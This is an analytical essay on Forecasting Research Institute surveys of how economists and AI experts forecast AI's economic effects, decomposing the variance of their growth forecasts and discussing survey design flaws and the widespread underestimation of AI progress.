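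Participants also forecast American economic growth and other outcomes, overall and assuming each scenario came true. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their median forecast for annual growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 was 2.5 percent overall, 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one.

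The growth forecasts differ little for such different technologies. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

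### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the spread in these forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about the economy. They pooled the forecasts by imagining a draw in three stages: pick a scenario, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from the range that forecaster considers possible. Forecasters who think a scenario likely are more likely to be picked for it. The total variance (the square of the standard deviation) then splits into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares are:

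| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

About 5 percent of the variance lies between scenarios, but nearly all of that is each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement between people makes up 16.4 percent of the total variance, and only about 2 percent of that disagreement concerns the pace of AI.

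A small example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose there are two forecasters, and each one's growth forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point in any scenario. That contributes a variance of 1. They agree that growth will be 2 percent without rapid AI and 3 percent with it, but one gives rapid AI a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. The variance between scenarios is

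chance of rapid AI × chance of no rapid AI × (difference in growth)² = 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16

Each forecaster's probability is 0.1 away from the average, so their disagreement about pace contributes 0.1² × 1² = 0.01. The other 0.15 comes from their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Now suppose both give rapid AI a 20 percent chance, but one expects growth to be a point higher than the other in every scenario. Each is half a point from the average, so this disagreement contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The table compares these cases with one in which rapid AI adds ten points to growth instead of one.

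| Case | Own uncertainty, given the scenario | Disagreement, given the scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 10% and 30%; rapid AI adds 1 point | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Same chance; growth forecasts 1 point apart | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chances of 10% and 30%; rapid AI adds 10 points | 1 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

A threefold disagreement about the chance of rapid AI produces very little variance if rapid AI would barely change growth. If the effect on growth were ten times as large, the same disagreement would produce a hundred times the variance.

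### Why pace counts for so little

The published shares imply that economists think rapid AI would add about one percentage point to annual growth, and that the probabilities they assign to it have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about pace therefore shifts their growth forecasts by only about 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points for disagreement about growth within a scenario. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario is about 1.3 points.

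The 0.3 percent is small partly because most economists don't think rapid AI would matter much for growth by 2030. They do disagree about the chance of rapid AI, with the middle half of their answers running from 7 to 20 percent. If they thought rapid AI would add more than about seven points to growth, and their other disagreements stayed the same size, the pace of AI would become the larger source of disagreement.

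This may explain why Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about "the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham was describing a wider debate, which includes people who expect AI to transform the economy within years. Karger and colleagues give an illustration closer to that debate. One forecaster expects 8 percent growth if AI progress is rapid and thinks rapid progress has a 40 percent chance, while the other expects 6 percent growth and gives it a 10 percent chance. In this illustration, disagreement about pace makes up 11 percent of the variance and disagreement within scenarios only 3 percent.

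In the survey, disagreement about pace never accounts for more than 0.8 percent of the variance, for any group, outcome or date. The share from disagreement about the outcome given the scenario varies much more. It is 62 percent when AI experts forecast the proportion of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, far more than the share from each expert's own uncertainty.

Because the analysis compares rapid progress with everything else, the share of variance between scenarios equals the squared correlation (r²) between rapid progress and growth. For economists, the correlation is about 0.23 in the pooled forecast for 2030 and about the same for 2050. This weak correlation reflects both each economist's own uncertainty about the future and the differences between economists.

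### Whether beliefs about pace and effect go together

Even if pace contributes little to the variance, people who expect rapid progress might also expect it to have larger effects. Karger and colleagues checked this by splitting economists into two groups at the median probability they gave to the rapid scenario and comparing the groups' median forecasts of annual growth. They did not calculate a correlation coefficient.

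| Economists | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth in 2045–2049 | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress less likely | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Rapid progress more likely | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Experts who thought rapid progress more likely expected slightly less growth from it in 2030 but more in the late 2040s. The forecasts from the two halves of the sample overlap so much that neither difference is strong evidence.

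Beliefs about different economic effects are much more closely related. Among economists who forecast growth of at least 5 percent to 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 in that scenario was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the other economists. Among superforecasters the medians were 30 and 59 percent, although only ten expected such fast growth. People who think AI would cause a boom also tend to think it would replace many workers, but they may not expect such AI soon.

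For these respondents, the pace of AI to 2030 and the size of its economic effect look like largely separate uncertainties. A model that derives one from the other would leave out most of the disagreement. But this result describes opinions, and the survey's design could have produced part of it.

### Coarse scenarios

The analysis merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which may be a problem. Karger and colleagues had to do this because they asked for a full range of outcomes only overall and for the rapid scenario. Economists disagree most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17 to 60 percent. The merged scenario ignores this, so some disagreement about AI is counted as disagreement about the economy.

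The error is probably small because median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so even large differences in the probabilities economists give them have little effect. A rough calculation from the published medians and ranges suggests that keeping all three scenarios separate would raise disagreement about pace from 0.3 to about 2 percent of the variance, or from a fiftieth to around an eighth of all disagreement between economists. That increase is meaningful but doesn't reverse the result.

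Participants could also imagine different things under the same label. One economist might picture AI that only just qualifies as rapid, while another might picture AI far more advanced than that. Karger and colleagues accept this but think it had a limited effect, because participants' written reasons were fairly similar. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than described.

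Their methods may also have reduced the influence of the most dramatic views. They capped growth at 10 percent a year in the pooled distributions to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. They also excluded inconsistent answers, which tend to come from people who give rapid AI a substantial chance and a large effect on growth but state a narrow range for growth overall. This removed 7 percent of economists' growth forecasts for 2030, 22 percent of AI experts' and 38 percent of the public's. The pace of AI matters a great deal in the excluded forecasts, so leaving them out probably understates its share of the variance.

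### An early deadline

The dates are a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years to the *start* of 2030, almost a year before AI has to reach the level described. Even someone who expected AI at that level to transform the economy could reasonably forecast ordinary growth.

Even in forecasts for the late 2040s, which leave plenty of time for AI to affect growth, disagreement about the pace of AI makes up only 0.3 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts. But the scenarios do not specify what happens to AI after 2030. If two economists accept the same scenario for 2030 but disagree about the next fifteen years of AI progress, the analysis counts this as disagreement about the economy. This could partly explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 12 percent of the variance in forecasts of labour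 force participation for 2030 to 40 percent for 2050.

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, is an example. The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, so the scenario made little difference to a forecast for 2050. In a related survey, they had forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, against the economists' 2.5 percent for the late 2040s. Under the analysis, nearly all of this gap would count as disagreement about economics, even though a large part of it concerns what AI will be able to do.

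Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from its spread through the economy more than ten years ahead. If AI can run new companies with few human employees, it can spread without waiting for existing firms to adopt it, and better AI speeds up adoption. For 2030, though, the blogger finds it plausible that most of the disagreement is about adoption. The finding that pace and effect are separate is therefore fairly credible for the next few years but doubtful for 2050.

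### Scenarios that economists find implausible

Someone who thinks a scenario is nearly impossible may not take it seriously enough to work out its consequences. An economist might agree to assume "rapid progress" but forecast growth for a milder version. This would make rapid AI seem less important and reduce the share of variance due to pace.

The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. If economists discount scenarios they find implausible, those who thought rapid progress less likely should have forecast a smaller effect from it. They did for the late 2040s, but not for 2030. The survey's interface also prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

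The split also depends on who answered. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. Bayesian Investor suspects that AI company employees who had seen the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey. There's no direct evidence for this, but even a few dozen more respondents who expected explosive growth could have changed the split considerably.

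### A panel that asks the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with 339 experts and sends them a new survey every month. In its early results, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the variance, whereas in economists' growth forecasts individual uncertainty contributes about five times as much as disagreement. The questions probably explain part of the difference, because American growth has a long and fairly steady record that everyone can start from, and most measures of AI progress do not.

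In February 2026 LEAP repeated a shorter version of the economic survey. Karger and colleagues report that the economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20 percent, twice the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both surveys. This fits the idea that the pace of AI and its economic effect are separate, but it is a weak test, because if rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, a ten-point rise in its probability should add only 0.1 points to the forecast.

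LEAP can also track how respondents' views change. In April and May 2026, it repeated a question it had first asked nine months earlier about AI's overall impact by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the election analyst Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

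These averages combine changes in both directions. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, about 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one, and the rest changed theirs by one level or less.

If people who raise their estimate of AI's impact also move their AGI date earlier, that would be some evidence that the two forecasts are linked in individuals' thinking, not just correlated across the group. However, both changes could be responses to the same news.

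### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked participants what *percentage of the panel* would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute then mistakenly reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance that rapid progress would happen.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, so two experts can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be close to the moderate description, but expects 20 percent of judges to choose slow, 60 percent moderate and 20 percent rapid. That expert would answer 20 percent for rapid progress while thinking it had no chance of being the most popular choice. Another expert might think there was a 20 percent chance that progress would be so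 clearly rapid that every judge would choose that description, and that otherwise none would. That expert's average prediction for the rapid share of the vote would also be 20 percent.

After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The economic study avoided the problem by having respondents give the probability that each scenario would be the *most commonly chosen*. Its figure of 14 percent is therefore a probability, but it still concerns a panel's choice and is not directly comparable with the 23 percent.

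However, the economic study showed participants averages from the earlier survey, in which slow progress received 30 percent of votes, moderate 48 percent and rapid 22 percent. Anyone who was unsure could have started from those numbers, which would bring people's probabilities closer together and make their disagreement about the pace of AI seem smaller than it is.

Readers also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that participants had no slower option. But participants only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected AI to stall could still choose "slow". With METR's time horizon at 27 hours by late 2026, the slow scenario's description already looks dated for software, but not for household robots.

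### When most forecasters make the same mistake

A variance decomposition can detect only errors that differ between people. If everyone underestimates the pace of AI by the same amount, they will seem to agree about it. There is good evidence that most forecasters did underestimate it.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP member, included his own forecasts. The table gives some of his examples. It also gives the median LEAP expert's forecast for a test of hard programming problems, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

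| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
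| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the groups that surveys rely on underestimated the pace of AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast overall, but it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

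Todd attributes many of his own forecasting misses to a single judgement. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low at once. If other people did the same, one hidden uncertainty explains errors in forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue.

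Several misses in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because five unbiased forecasts are much more likely to all be too low if their errors are correlated. Todd also chose which forecasts to revisit, so the list isn't a random sample. Still, it does show that a forecaster's accuracy in predicting several AI benchmarks doesn't amount to several separate tests of their judgement.

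Shared errors don't average out, so they also limit how accurate a large panel can be. If the errors of the 231 experts in LEAP's February survey correlated at only 0.2, their average forecast would be about as accurate as that of five independent experts.

Adding another kind of forecaster helps only if that group makes different mistakes. In LEAP's late-2025 survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' written reasons differed much more than their numbers. Some described the investment boom as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enormous revenues. The agreement on numbers is somewhat more reassuring if participants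 reached them through different reasoning, but both groups could still have started from the same published trend.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that none has appeared. AI has progressed faster than expected while the economy has stayed close to forecasts. This could be because the pace of AI and its economic effects are separate uncertainties, or because the effects are large but take several years to arrive, and growth figures to 2026 are consistent with both explanations.
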